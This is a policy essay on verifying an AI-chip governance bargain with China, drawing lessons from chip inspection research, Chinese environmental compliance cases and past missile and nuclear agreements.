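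Size is a bigger obstacle for AI chips. An Ascend 950 die covers about 4 cm², more than 400 times the area photographed on the 28 nm chip. At the same speed and error rate, one microscope would need about 15,000 hours, or 20 months, and the software would raise some 150,000 false alarms. SMIC's 7 nm-class circuits would also need sharper pictures because they are finer. Inspectors could photograph only the part of the die that holds the governance feature, which might take days, but they would learn nothing about the rest. The process also destroys the chip. Dorschel and colleagues say that non-destructive methods either need a particle accelerator or give less detailed images.

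Work on newer chips has mostly addressed other parts of the problem. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers tried to secure 7 nm chip layouts against tampering before manufacture. Even their best layouts still had some weaknesses.

AI chips also combine several dies in one package, and an inspector may want to check the package without taking it apart. *ChipletQuake* (2025) proposes using one trusted die to detect changes in its neighbours by measuring the electrical properties of the power supply they share. Both sides of a bargain would have to trust whoever made that die. X-rays are another option, but *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) finds that the kind of package used for AI chips can be hard to inspect unless its designers plan for inspection. None of these three studies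 compared a finished AI chip with its approved design.

A more basic difficulty is that Puschner's and Dorschel's teams both assumed that the design was trustworthy and the factory might not be. With an Ascend, a perfect match between chip and design would only show that SMIC had built what Huawei drew. Inspectors would also have to understand the design well enough to know that it contained nothing unwelcome. Baker and colleagues say that checking a scanned layout against a readable description of the circuit is an unsolved research problem, and recommend open, heavily vetted designs for the security parts. Dorschel and colleagues say that no practical defence exists against a factory with unlimited freedom to alter chips. A Chinese fab acting on Beijing's orders could come close to having that freedom.

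### What a random sample can show

Inspectors would not need to test every chip. If a share *q* of the chips lacks the feature, *n* random samples will include at least one of them with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 1% of chips lack the agreed feature, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of chips. The last column of the table below shows how many chips each share would be of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

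| Share without the feature | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one | Ungoverned chips in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 150,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,500 |

Inspectors can easily have 300 chips sign a challenge, but photographing 300 whole dies is not feasible. Examining five dies under a microscope would give them a 95% chance of finding an altered one only if at least 45% of all the dies were altered. Such a small sample is still useful against a designer who weakens the feature on every chip, because every die would show the change.

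The formula also assumes that every chip is equally likely to be picked, which is hard to arrange once chips have left the factory. Suppose China spreads its chips evenly over 100 data centres, and all the ungoverned ones are in a single building. Inspectors who visit three sites at random and test 100 chips at each have a 3% chance of finding a violation, compared with the 95% that the formula gives for 300 chips. If they drew 300 serial numbers from the national register instead, they would have to visit about 95 of the sites. Sampling at the packaging plant avoids the travel but would not detect anything owners do to the chips later.

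Sampling cannot reveal chips outside the stock that inspectors sample from. If China declares 1.5 million governed chips and keeps another 100,000 off the register, inspectors could test all 1.5 million and find nothing wrong. They would also miss chips in exempt military buildings. Scher and Thiergart, who propose checking a few randomly chosen chips against the design, would rely on fab inspections and inventory audits to catch what sampling misses.

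### Missing, switched off or working only on request

A chip can fail to comply in three ways, and each needs a different check.

| State of the feature | What inspectors would find | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The chip cannot produce a valid signature | Challenges to a random sample, and photographs of a few dies |
| Present but switched off | The layout is correct, but the chip does not respond | Unannounced challenges while the chip is in normal use |
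| Working only on request | The chip passes every test | Independent measurements between tests |

Photographs cannot reveal whether a feature is switched off, because the circuit is present either way. An owner might leave it off to save effort or hide activity, as some Chinese factories have done with pollution equipment. The formula for sampling chips also applies to checks at random times. If a feature is off 10% of the time, 29 challenges at independent random moments have a 95% chance of catching it off at least once, if the owner cannot switch it on when a challenge arrives.

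An owner who can do that has a feature that works only on request, and more challenges will not reveal this. A valid signature is not conclusive either, because people with physical possession of the hardware have defeated some commercial attestation features. Inspectors would need evidence from a source other than the chip.

Baker and colleagues describe two sources of such evidence, power meters and devices that record the data passing between chips. Suppose 1,000 chips register as idle for 40% of the week, but a meter on the building shows a constant draw of 1 MW. Inspectors could then ask what the chips had been doing. The meter would also detect undeclared chips running in the same building, and operators could add it to chips that never had a governance feature. But the owner would have to be unable to tamper with the meter, and researchers still have to work out how to accurately predict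 how much power a given AI task should use.

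## China's record with environmental rules that paid for compliance

In the 2000s, the Chinese government paid coal plants to install pollution equipment, and many plants then left it switched off. The government found out and changed what it paid for. The cases of two industrial gases, CFC-11, which a treaty bans, and HFC-23, which foreign buyers paid factories to destroy, also provide evidence of how Chinese producers behave when money or a ban depends on what they report. In all three cases, researchers could eventually check the reports against measurements the producers did not control.

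### Scrubbers that stood idle

The coal plants had scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas by spraying it with limestone and water. Running one takes limestone, electricity and staff. Xu's *Environmental Policy and Air Pollution in China* (2021) gives running costs of $1.80 to $4.10 per megawatt-hour of electricity, based on figures from six plants.

From 2004, a new plant with a scrubber could sell its electricity for about $2.20 more per megawatt-hour. In June 2006 the government extended this premium to older plants fitted with scrubbers. *China's rapid deployment of SO2 scrubbers* (Xu, Williams and Socolow, 2009) reports that the share of coal capacity with scrubbers rose from 10% at the end of 2005 to 48% two years later. In each of those two years, China installed about as much scrubber capacity as the United States had built up over three decades.

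In April 2007, after field inspections, China's environment agency announced that fewer than 40% of the new scrubbers were running reliably and continuously. In Jiangsu, a coastal province with a relatively good environmental record, plants reported that their scrubbers ran more than 90% of the time, but later checks found that the figure was about 60%.

A plant that left its scrubber off saved the running cost and kept the premium unless somebody caught it. In Xu's calculation, running the scrubber pays only if the chance of getting caught is greater than

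running cost / (premium + pollution fee + fine).

Before 2007, inspectors had to catch 2/(2.20 + 0.70), or 69%, of violators to make compliance worthwhile for a plant with a running cost of $2 and a pollution fee of $0.70, and few inspectorates catch that many.

In July 2007 the government added a fine of up to $11 per megawatt-hour, which lowered the figure to 2/13.90, or 14%. It also required plants to install monitors that continuously sent readings to the authorities. Xu and colleagues describe a premium that shrank as the scrubber's running time fell and became a growing fine below 80%, while Xu's book describes fixed bands. In both accounts, the largest fine was about five times the premium.

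Jiangsu's scrubbers ran 62% of the time in May 2007 and 97% in July. The fine, the monitors and a higher pollution fee all started in Jiangsu that July, so nobody can tell which of them caused the increase. Managers also risked dismissal for cheating, and one person told Xu that "the money is not theirs, but the positions are." Almost all the plants belonged to the state, so the fines did not come out of the managers' own money.

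The 97% figure depends on the monitors. A 2004 survey found that only a fifth of such monitors worked normally, and in 2008 the authorities caught three plants that had capped the readings their monitors could report. Inspectors therefore also compared the readings with limestone receipts, electricity use and the output of gypsum, which scrubbers produce as waste. Removing 10,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide takes about 16,000 tonnes of limestone and leaves about 27,000 tonnes of gypsum, so a manager who made up a removal figure would also have had to falsify the limestone and gypsum records to match.

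Under a chip deal, paying China for each chip that carries the agreed feature would repeat the mistake of the 2004 premium. Washington could instead release supplies based on how much of the time declared chips attest, and check that figure against power use. The scrubber case suggests that this would work much better, as long as China stood to lose several times what it would save by cheating.

### Checking the monitors from space

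Tighter limits gave plants a new reason to cheat. In July 2014, the limit on sulphur dioxide in existing coal plants' exhaust fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre, with a limit of 50 in the most polluted and populous regions. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared readings from the plants' monitors with readings from a NASA satellite.

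A satellite measures sulphur dioxide from every source in an area, so the researchers used 35 plants that each accounted for at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres. They controlled for weather and season. The table shows their results converted to percentages.

| Regions | New limit (mg/m³) | Change according to the plants' monitors | Change according to the satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
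| Less polluted | 200 | −28% | −19% |
| Most polluted | 50 | −40% | None |

Satellite data broadly confirmed the fall in emissions in the less polluted regions. In the regions with the strictest limit, plants reported the largest fall, but the satellite data showed none. Some plants in those regions also reported much better compliance after gaps of a few weeks in their data. Karplus and colleagues consider falsified readings plausible, but plants might also have moved production to units without monitors. The equivalent in a chip agreement would be moving work from governed chips to ungoverned ones.

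The result for the strictest regions is based on few plants, probably seven or eight. The satellite estimate is precise enough to rule out a 40% fall but not one of 10% or 15%. Plants in those regions admitted to exceeding the new limit about half the time after the deadline, so not all of them falsified their data. According to the paper, penalties for false data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. A chip agreement should do the reverse and punish forging an attestation more heavily than openly switching off a feature.

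The scrubber policy eventually succeeded. Xu reports that most scrubbers now work properly and that China's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen to their lowest level in more than four decades. It helped that only about 500 plants had scrubbers in 2009, few enough to visit frequently.

Smaller polluters are harder to police, and Xu simulated a system for them in which cheap remote checks flag suspects for inspectors to visit. With 40,000 inspectors, compliance settled at either about 27% or nearly 100%, depending on where it started. Inspectors can visit everyone the checks flag if few polluters cheat, but if many do, the inspectors cannot keep up, so cheating stays profitable and more polluters join in. This is only a model, but attestation followed by site visits would work similarly, which is a reason to start with a small class of chips that inspectors can cover thoroughly.

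### How monitoring stations found undeclared CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has banned its production worldwide since 2010. Nobody had declared any new production when scientists noticed that the gas was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected.

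Their method resembles the accounting that inspectors use for nuclear material, with the whole atmosphere as the store:

emissions = yearly change in the stock + amount that breaks down in a year.

About 2% of the CFC-11 in the air breaks down each year, so if the total falls by only 1%, new emissions must have replaced the other 1%. Some emissions were expected because old foam leaks CFC-11, but those should decline over time. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that emissions had risen instead. According to the industry group EFCTC, the paper estimated the unexpected emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000.

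This showed that somebody was probably making CFC-11, but not where. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which record a spike whenever polluted air blows past. The spikes grew after 2012, while stations outside Asia recorded nothing similar, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

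The researchers then used weather data to simulate where the polluted air came from. Annual emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for 40% to 60% of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest, partly because monitoring stations cover much of the world poorly.

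The stations could not identify a factory or even an industry as the source. Campaigners at the Environmental Investigation Agency and reporters at the *New York Times* traced the gas to Chinese foam makers who used it. The Chinese authorities also found and closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) reports that by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes, below their level before the increase.

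The increase had begun in 2013, so the illegal production continued for about five years before scientists published evidence of it. It then largely stopped within about a year. No study has separated the effect of the crackdown from that of the publicity, but the timing suggests that exposure helped end the production.

Outsiders knew roughly how much CFC-11 was involved before they knew who was responsible. In the case of the TSMC dies in Huawei's chips, they learned who was responsible first. That would usually be the order under a chip agreement too, because no instrument measures the world's stock of AI chips. Even for CFC-11, atmospheric measurements give only a lower bound on production, since much of the gas stays inside the foam for years.

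### Paying factories to destroy HFC-23

HFC-23 is a waste gas from making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics. A tonne of it warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Between 2003 and 2014, a UN scheme called the Clean Development Mechanism let factories in China and other developing countries earn carbon credits for destroying the gas and sell them to richer countries.

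Destroying a tonne of the waste gas earned about $140,000 in credits, 70 times what it cost, according to the campaigning article *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*. At those prices, a factory whose waste was 2% of its HCFC-22 output would earn $2,800 for each tonne of HCFC-22. Running the process badly enough to raise the waste to 3% would increase that to $4,200, and destroying the extra gas would cost only $20.

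Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, examined how the scheme's safeguards meant to prevent this had worked in practice. Calel (2011), in a comment on the study, called its evidence compelling and concluded that the scheme appeared to have encouraged factories to produce more HFC-23. The campaign group CDM Watch accused factories of deliberately running their processes to maximise credits.

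The incentive also existed outside China. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (2015) found that every Russian project that earned credits under a related scheme for destroying HFC-23 or another potent gas produced more waste gas. The damage to the climate is less certain than the incentive. The factories destroyed the extra gas, and the harm came from buyers who used the undeserved credits to justify their own emissions. The scheme also failed to credit some real reductions, which may have offset much of that harm.

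Schneider proposed a low cap on the waste that could earn credits. If factories could claim credits only for waste up to 1% of output, they would earn $1,400 per tonne of HCFC-22 whether their actual waste was 2% or 3%, so they would have no reason to produce more waste.

Chip negotiators could make the same mistake by rewarding China for each ungoverned chip that it surrenders or converts. If the reward were high enough, it would be profitable to make ungoverned chips just to surrender them. Rewarding each governed chip would be a milder mistake, since it would encourage China to make more chips overall. Negotiators could avoid both problems by fixing the number of eligible chips at the start, using figures from a date before anyone knew of the offer.

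### Reported destruction and the measured air

Paying factories by the tonne to destroy HFC-23 worked while the payments lasted. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, compared reported emissions with air measurements from five remote stations. The two agreed well in most of the years when factories were earning credits, and emissions fell to a low in 2009. Credits then declined, reported destruction under the scheme reached zero by the end of 2014, and emissions rose again.

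China then reported that it had destroyed 45% of its HFC-23 in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017. India ordered its factories to destroy all of theirs. These steps should have cut global emissions by 87%, to 2,400 tonnes in 2017. Measured emissions were about 14,900 tonnes that year and a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018.

A rough calculation puts 2018 emissions of HFC-23 at 15,300 tonnes, within the paper's margin of error. The gas's concentration rose by 1.1 parts per trillion that year, which is about 13,600 tonnes. Emissions also had to replace the gas that broke down, which each year is 1/228 of the total stock of 31.1 parts per trillion, or about 1,700 tonnes. No plausible error would reduce the total to 2,400 tonnes.

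Remote stations cannot show which country is responsible, but China was making 68% of the world's HCFC-22. If China's reports were right, India's emissions would have had to rise by 690% to make up the difference. Stanley and colleagues could not rule out undeclared production of HCFC-22 as another explanation.

*Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) used measurements from the Gosan station to estimate eastern China's emissions separately. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which China accepted in 2021, requires countries to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". China reported emitting 1,100 tonnes in 2021, but eastern China alone emitted about 4,600. By 2023 the region's emissions were 30% below their 2018 level, but at 5,600 tonnes they were still about the same as in 2015, before China reported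 destroying nearly all of its waste gas.

Other known industrial sources could account for at most 1,500 tonnes of the gap worldwide. About two thirds of the gap is outside eastern China, in places such as India, Russia and the rest of China, which the stations observe poorly or not at all.

The latest global measurements, in the treaty science panel's *SAP Report on HFC-23*, show that emissions in 2023 were similar to those in 2022. The unexplained gap for 2023 was between 11,400 and 12,800 tonnes, according to a summary by EFCTC (2025).

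Chinese officials describe the same period as a success. In September 2026, Xu Bijiu, a vice-minister of ecology and environment, said that China had destroyed 17,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year for five years, according to *La Chine dépasse ses objectifs de réduction des gaz à effet de serre* (2026), published by a state-run site. This could be true and consistent with the measurements. If China destroyed 17,000 tonnes in 2023 and eastern China released 5,600, Chinese factories destroyed about 75% of their waste gas, far below the 99.8% that China has reported since 2018.

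UN subsidies helped Chinese factories install incinerators, but rules to enforce their use remained in draft, according to The Daily Climate's *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels*. An official named Seki told Inside Climate News, for *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*, that countries' figures for destruction are "taken at the face value" and that no cases of non-compliance were under investigation. The contrast with the credit years suggests that compliance depended on payment, and that an inducement delivered in instalments might keep China compliant only while deliveries continued.

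### Central intent and local evasion

The scrubber cheating went against Beijing's wishes. The central government aimed to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 10% in five years, and it raised the penalties after its own agency publicised the idle scrubbers. Plant managers saved money by cheating, and local officials sometimes helped them. A survey that Xu cites found that polluters facing a fine typically negotiated with the local environment bureau or asked the local government to intervene. Karplus and colleagues found that, within the strictest regions, compliance was lowest among small plants under county governments.

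Pressure from Beijing can also make reporting less honest. Xu points out that when Beijing gives local governments and firms demanding targets, changing the numbers is easier than cutting the pollution. If Beijing ordered every data centre to reach 99% attestation, some operators would probably report 99% whatever the true rate, and Beijing might unknowingly pass false figures to Washington.

Beijing reduced this problem for scrubbers by sending the monitors' data to several agencies and having four levels of government inspect the plants, which gave managers fewer chances to bribe the right person. A chip agreement could include the same arrangement inside China, in addition to foreign inspections.

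The CFC-11 production also looks like local evasion. No evidence has emerged that Beijing ordered or wanted it, and it saved foam makers money while embarrassing the government. HFC-23 is harder to explain this way. The factories may have deceived the ministry, but national officials have kept reporting near-total destruction of the gas for years after scientists published measurements that contradict it. Outsiders can't tell whether the officials believe the figures, but Beijing acted much faster on CFC-11.

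One likely reason is that Beijing wanted some of these results more than others. Cleaner air benefits Chinese cities, while destroying HFC-23 mostly benefits the rest of the world, and the factories have to pay for it. Governance features on chips would be more like HFC-23 destruction, because foreigners would want them more than Beijing would. China's strong enforcement on scrubbers therefore shows that its government can enforce such rules, but is weak evidence that it would choose to do so for chips.

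China has eliminated about 720,000 tonnes of ozone-destroying chemicals since it joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, more than all other developing countries together, according to Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026). The figure comes from the ministry, but even if it is somewhat too high, the amount of illegal CFC-11 was small compared with the total reduction.

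### How chips differ from gases

Scientists in South Korea could measure Chinese gas emissions without China's permission, and HFC-23 stays in the air so long that evidence of its release accumulates. Newer satellites can even measure emissions from single sites. Balasus and Cusworth (2026), in *Satellite observations of nitrous oxide emissions from adipic acid production*, found emissions of more than half a million tonnes a year from three Chinese chemical sites, which implies that the sites were making little use of cheap technology that prevents such emissions.

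An ungoverned chip releases nothing that identifies it. A data centre gives off heat, but so do many other buildings. CFC-11 production went undetected for five years, even though the detection method needed no access to China. Negotiators should therefore be cautious about how soon they would notice a hidden production line.

The penalties would also differ, because Beijing could fine a power company or dismiss its managers, while Washington could not do this to Huawei and could only withhold benefits from China. For HFC-23, China has so far lost nothing when measurements contradicted its reports. *L* in the compliance condition has thus been close to zero, so any saving from venting the gas made venting worthwhile. The continued emissions are therefore weak evidence of how China would behave if a false report would stop its supply of memory or spare parts.

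None of these environmental rules affected military power. Leaving a scrubber off saved a plant a few dollars per megawatt-hour, and the central government had no reason to help hide it. Hidden chips, however, could serve the armed forces or protect China if the agreement ended. Beijing might therefore order the evasion itself, in which case the inspectors who had caught local violators would be working for the government responsible.

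## The record of security agreements that exchanged benefits for restraint

China's promises about missile exports resemble a chip bargain more closely than its environmental rules do. Those promises limited what state-owned defence companies could export to countries Beijing wanted to arm, and the United States gave something in return. The best-known attempts to trade benefits for nuclear restraint involved Iraq, North Korea and Iran, which all ran secret programmes while letting inspectors see other facilities.

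### Missile exports and satellite launches

China's promises concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries. Its main limit covers missiles that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and an annex lists the parts and technology used to make them. China did not join, but it said in November 1991 and February 1992 that it would follow its guidelines, and the United States lifted sanctions it had imposed in 1991.

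Less than eight months later, China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan, according to a former CIA official quoted in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002), a dissertation that draws on interviews in both countries. Beijing denied the delivery, and could also argue that the M-11's advertised range of 290 km was just under the limit. But that range was for an 800 kg load, and the missile would fly farther with 500 kg. In October 1994 China agreed to judge missiles by how far they could fly with 500 kg, whatever their advertised range, and the United States lifted a second set of sanctions. A chip agreement would similarly need to judge chips by what they could do, because a maker could sell a fast chip with part of it switched off.

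China then stopped exporting complete missiles of this class, but its companies sold Pakistan and Iran the means to build their own. When American officials objected in 1995, Chinese officials said for the first time that their promise did not cover the annex. Medeiros describes a cycle that repeated through the decade. China exported something, denied it and, under pressure, gave a narrow assurance. American officials then overstated its scope, and China used the narrower reading to justify the next export.

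The main economic incentive was permission to launch American satellites, which earned China $15 million to $30 million per launch. In 1998 Washington offered more launches, a blanket waiver of the sanctions that restricted them, and support for joining the Missile Technology Control Regime, but China refused. Medeiros explains that by then Beijing treated missile exports as a political matter, tied to American arms sales to Taiwan.

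A political concession had worked better the year before. China agreed to stop sending anti-ship missiles to Iran, which had received about 150 of the 400 it had ordered. The agreement was part of a summit at which President Clinton privately assured Jiang Zemin that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. If Beijing wanted ungoverned chips mainly for a conflict over Taiwan, memory chips and spare parts might likewise be the wrong things to offer.

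### The exchange of November 2000

On November 21, 2000, China said it would not help any country develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and promised to publish export controls. In return, less than an hour later, Washington waived sanctions for past sales to Pakistan and Iran and resumed processing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets (Scoblic, 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*).

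*China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015), a review for the US Congress, cites a newspaper report that a Chinese company sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components in the first months of 2001. On September 1 of that year, the State Department imposed sanctions on the company for missile exports to Pakistan and blocked satellite exports to China for two years. According to the Arms Control Association (2001), the dispute was partly about missile contracts signed before China's pledge, and Secretary of State Colin Powell wanted China to address them.

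China published the promised export controls in August 2002, 21 months after the pledge and two months before a presidential summit. New American sanctions in 2003 blocked satellite exports again. According to Kan, no president has issued a waiver for a satellite export since 1998, so China never received the launches that were supposed to be its main reward. Washington could say China had broken the deal first, but Chinese officials could also conclude that an American promise to process applications was worth little.

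China signed a contract for a second nuclear reactor in Pakistan in May 2004, shortly before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules would have restricted the sale. The rules did not apply because the contract already existed. A chip agreement would therefore have to set rules for chips already on order. Otherwise, Huawei and its customers would have a reason to sign large contracts during the negotiations.

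American intelligence learned of the M-11 delivery quickly, but Washington was slow to act. By August 1993 the CIA believed that Pakistan had received complete missiles. The State Department considered the evidence sufficient only to show that China had sent components, and imposed lighter sanctions. The administration did not officially find that China had sent complete missiles until 2000, and it waived the resulting sanctions as part of the November deal. The United States had also lifted the 1991 and 1993 sanctions after about a year in return for new promises. Under the compliance condition, penalties deter very little if they reliably end so soon.

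It is uncertain how much of this trade Beijing approved. The CIA's director told the Senate in 2002 that Chinese firms sometimes acted on their own but that the government condoned some of their activities. Beijing's response to known violators is better documented. Between 2004 and 2014, the United States sanctioned the trader Li Fangwei or his companies 14 times over missile sales to Iran. Kan notes that China did not arrest him, even though foreign reporters had been able to contact him.

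China's record on nuclear exports is better. In the early 1980s, Chinese companies sold nuclear equipment and materials abroad without international inspection, and China directly helped Pakistan's weapons programme. By the early 2000s, its nuclear exports were few and under inspection. Medeiros credits American incentives and penalties with much of the change, but thinks they worked because Chinese officials had come to accept the goal of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Many of the same officials regarded the missile rules as unfair. Beijing's suspicion of tracking features suggests that it would view chip governance more like the missile rules than the nuclear ones.

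### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, or knowingly help anyone else do so. The agreement still allowed ordinary espionage. Washington offered no goods in return, but it had been preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals, and the agreement made those sanctions less likely.

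Nine months later, the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report on 72 hacking groups that it believed operated from China or served Chinese interests. The report counted 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them at American organisations. Active break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

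It is hard to credit the agreement with the whole decline, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his campaign against officials who used state resources for themselves, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, stressed the department's indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014, according to MIT Technology Review. FireEye's Kevin Mandia also gave some credit to the threat of sanctions just before the agreement, NDTV reported.

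The fall might also be smaller than it looks. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly at its own clients, and it described the remaining hackers as more focused and calculated. If it detected half of all intrusions in 2014 but only a tenth in 2016, the true numbers would be about 140 and 50, a fall of 64% instead of 93%. In the Christian Science Monitor article *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?*, one critic said the sample was too small to show a rise or a fall.

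Thirteen of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan between the agreement and June 2016. In several cases FireEye saw them prepare files for removal but did not see them take any. Even proven theft would not have settled whether China had broken the agreement, because some data, such as data on navigation technology, could serve an army or a company. A chip agreement would face the same problem with a data centre that runs both exempt military work and work the agreement covers.

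In March 2018, the Office of the US Trade Representative concluded that China had violated the 2015 agreement on espionage. That July, the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). In a later update, quoted in FreightWaves' *USTR*, the trade office said that the theft had become more frequent and sophisticated since March. The office had a reason to stress violations because it was making the case for tariffs on Chinese goods, while the Obama administration had a reason to stress the agreement's success. Both accounts could be true if Chinese hacking fell for two or three years and then rose again as relations worsened.

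### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and can obtain civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, regularly checked Iraq's declared reactor fuel. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. Some of the work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors visited. The inspectors discovered the extent of the work about nine years after it began, only once Iraq had lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council had given them the right to go almost anywhere, and a defector had told them where to look.

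UN teams then dismantled the programme. The inspections at Tuwaitha had worked as designed but covered only declared material. Governments gave the IAEA a stronger system for other countries. Baker explains that inspectors under this system face a much lower political bar to investigating a suspect site.

### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

In the 1994 Agreed Framework, the United States promised North Korea 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two nuclear power reactors. In return, North Korea froze the plants at Yongbyon that could produce plutonium. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon, and the freeze lasted eight years. But in the late 1990s North Korea began to pursue uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb, with technology from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. American intelligence concluded in 2002, roughly five years later, that North Korea was trying to build an enrichment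 plant. The evidence came largely from North Korea's purchases, and outsiders did not see a working plant until North Korea showed one to visiting American scientists in 2010.

Washington and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors the next month, left the NPT, restarted its reactor and tested a bomb in 2006. The arrangement limited what Washington could lose, because the oil came in instalments and the promised reactors were never finished. But those reactors were already years behind schedule before the enrichment dispute, which made them a weak reason to comply.

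Stopping the oil also ended a plutonium freeze that had been working. A chip agreement could fail in the same way. If Washington stopped all supplies because of 5,000 ungoverned chips, China could switch off the feature on a million declared ones. Cutting supplies by half until China corrected the violation would leave it with supplies it could still lose, but would also halve the threshold in the compliance condition. A smaller first response therefore makes most sense for violations that look local or accidental.

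### Iran and the 2015 deal

Iran was also an NPT member with inspected facilities when it began secret enrichment work in 1985. An Iranian opposition group revealed undeclared sites in August 2002, including a large enrichment plant at Natanz that had been under construction since about 2000. In 2009 Western leaders announced that Iran was building another plant inside a mountain at Fordow. The UN Security Council began imposing sanctions in 2006, and relief from these and other sanctions was the main inducement in the 2015 deal.

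The negotiators designed the deal with Iran to make it hard to build another hidden enrichment plant. Iran accepted limits on enrichment, and inspectors could follow uranium from the mine and key centrifuge parts from the workshop, so a secret plant would have needed a secret supply of both. Iran also had to buy listed nuclear-related goods through one channel overseen by the UN Security Council. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return to protect Iran.

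The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, and no secret enrichment plant from that period has come to light. But inspectors found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, which they linked mainly to work from before 2004, so Iran's first declaration was still incomplete even though monitoring of new production had improved.

The extra monitoring ran for only about five years. If inspectors had a 30% chance each year of finding a hidden plant, there was about a 17% chance they would miss it in all five. The clean record is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that supply-chain monitoring would catch a patient violator.

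The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, less than two and a half years after sanctions relief began, and restored its own sanctions. President Trump objected that the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran kept within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in steps and ended the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's main nuclear sites when Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in August 2025.

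A second American and Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026, according to Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026). In June, Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum on how to end the war, and the IAEA's chief expected inspections to resume, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By November 19, inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

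The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium is 440.9 kg. That figure dates from June 13, 2025, and the agency cannot establish how much remains or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). A register of chips would go out of date in the same way if an agreement collapsed, and chips are easier to move than uranium.

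### The cases side by side

| Case | Benefit | What was hidden or disputed | Time until discovery | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq under the NPT | Civilian nuclear technology | Uranium enrichment | About 9 years | Forced dismantling after a war |
| North Korea, 1994 deal | Fuel oil and two reactors | Uranium enrichment | About 5 years | Oil stopped, freeze ended, bomb test |
| Iran before 2015 | Civilian nuclear technology | Uranium enrichment | 17 years, or about 2 for the large plant | Sanctions, then a new deal |
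| Iran, 2015 deal | Sanctions relief | No secret plant found | – | US withdrawal, then Iranian breaches |
| China, missiles, 1992 | Sanctions lifted | Missiles for Pakistan | Within a year | Sanctions for about a year |
| China, missiles, 2000 | Sanctions waived, satellite licences | Missile parts for Pakistan | Months | Satellite exports blocked |
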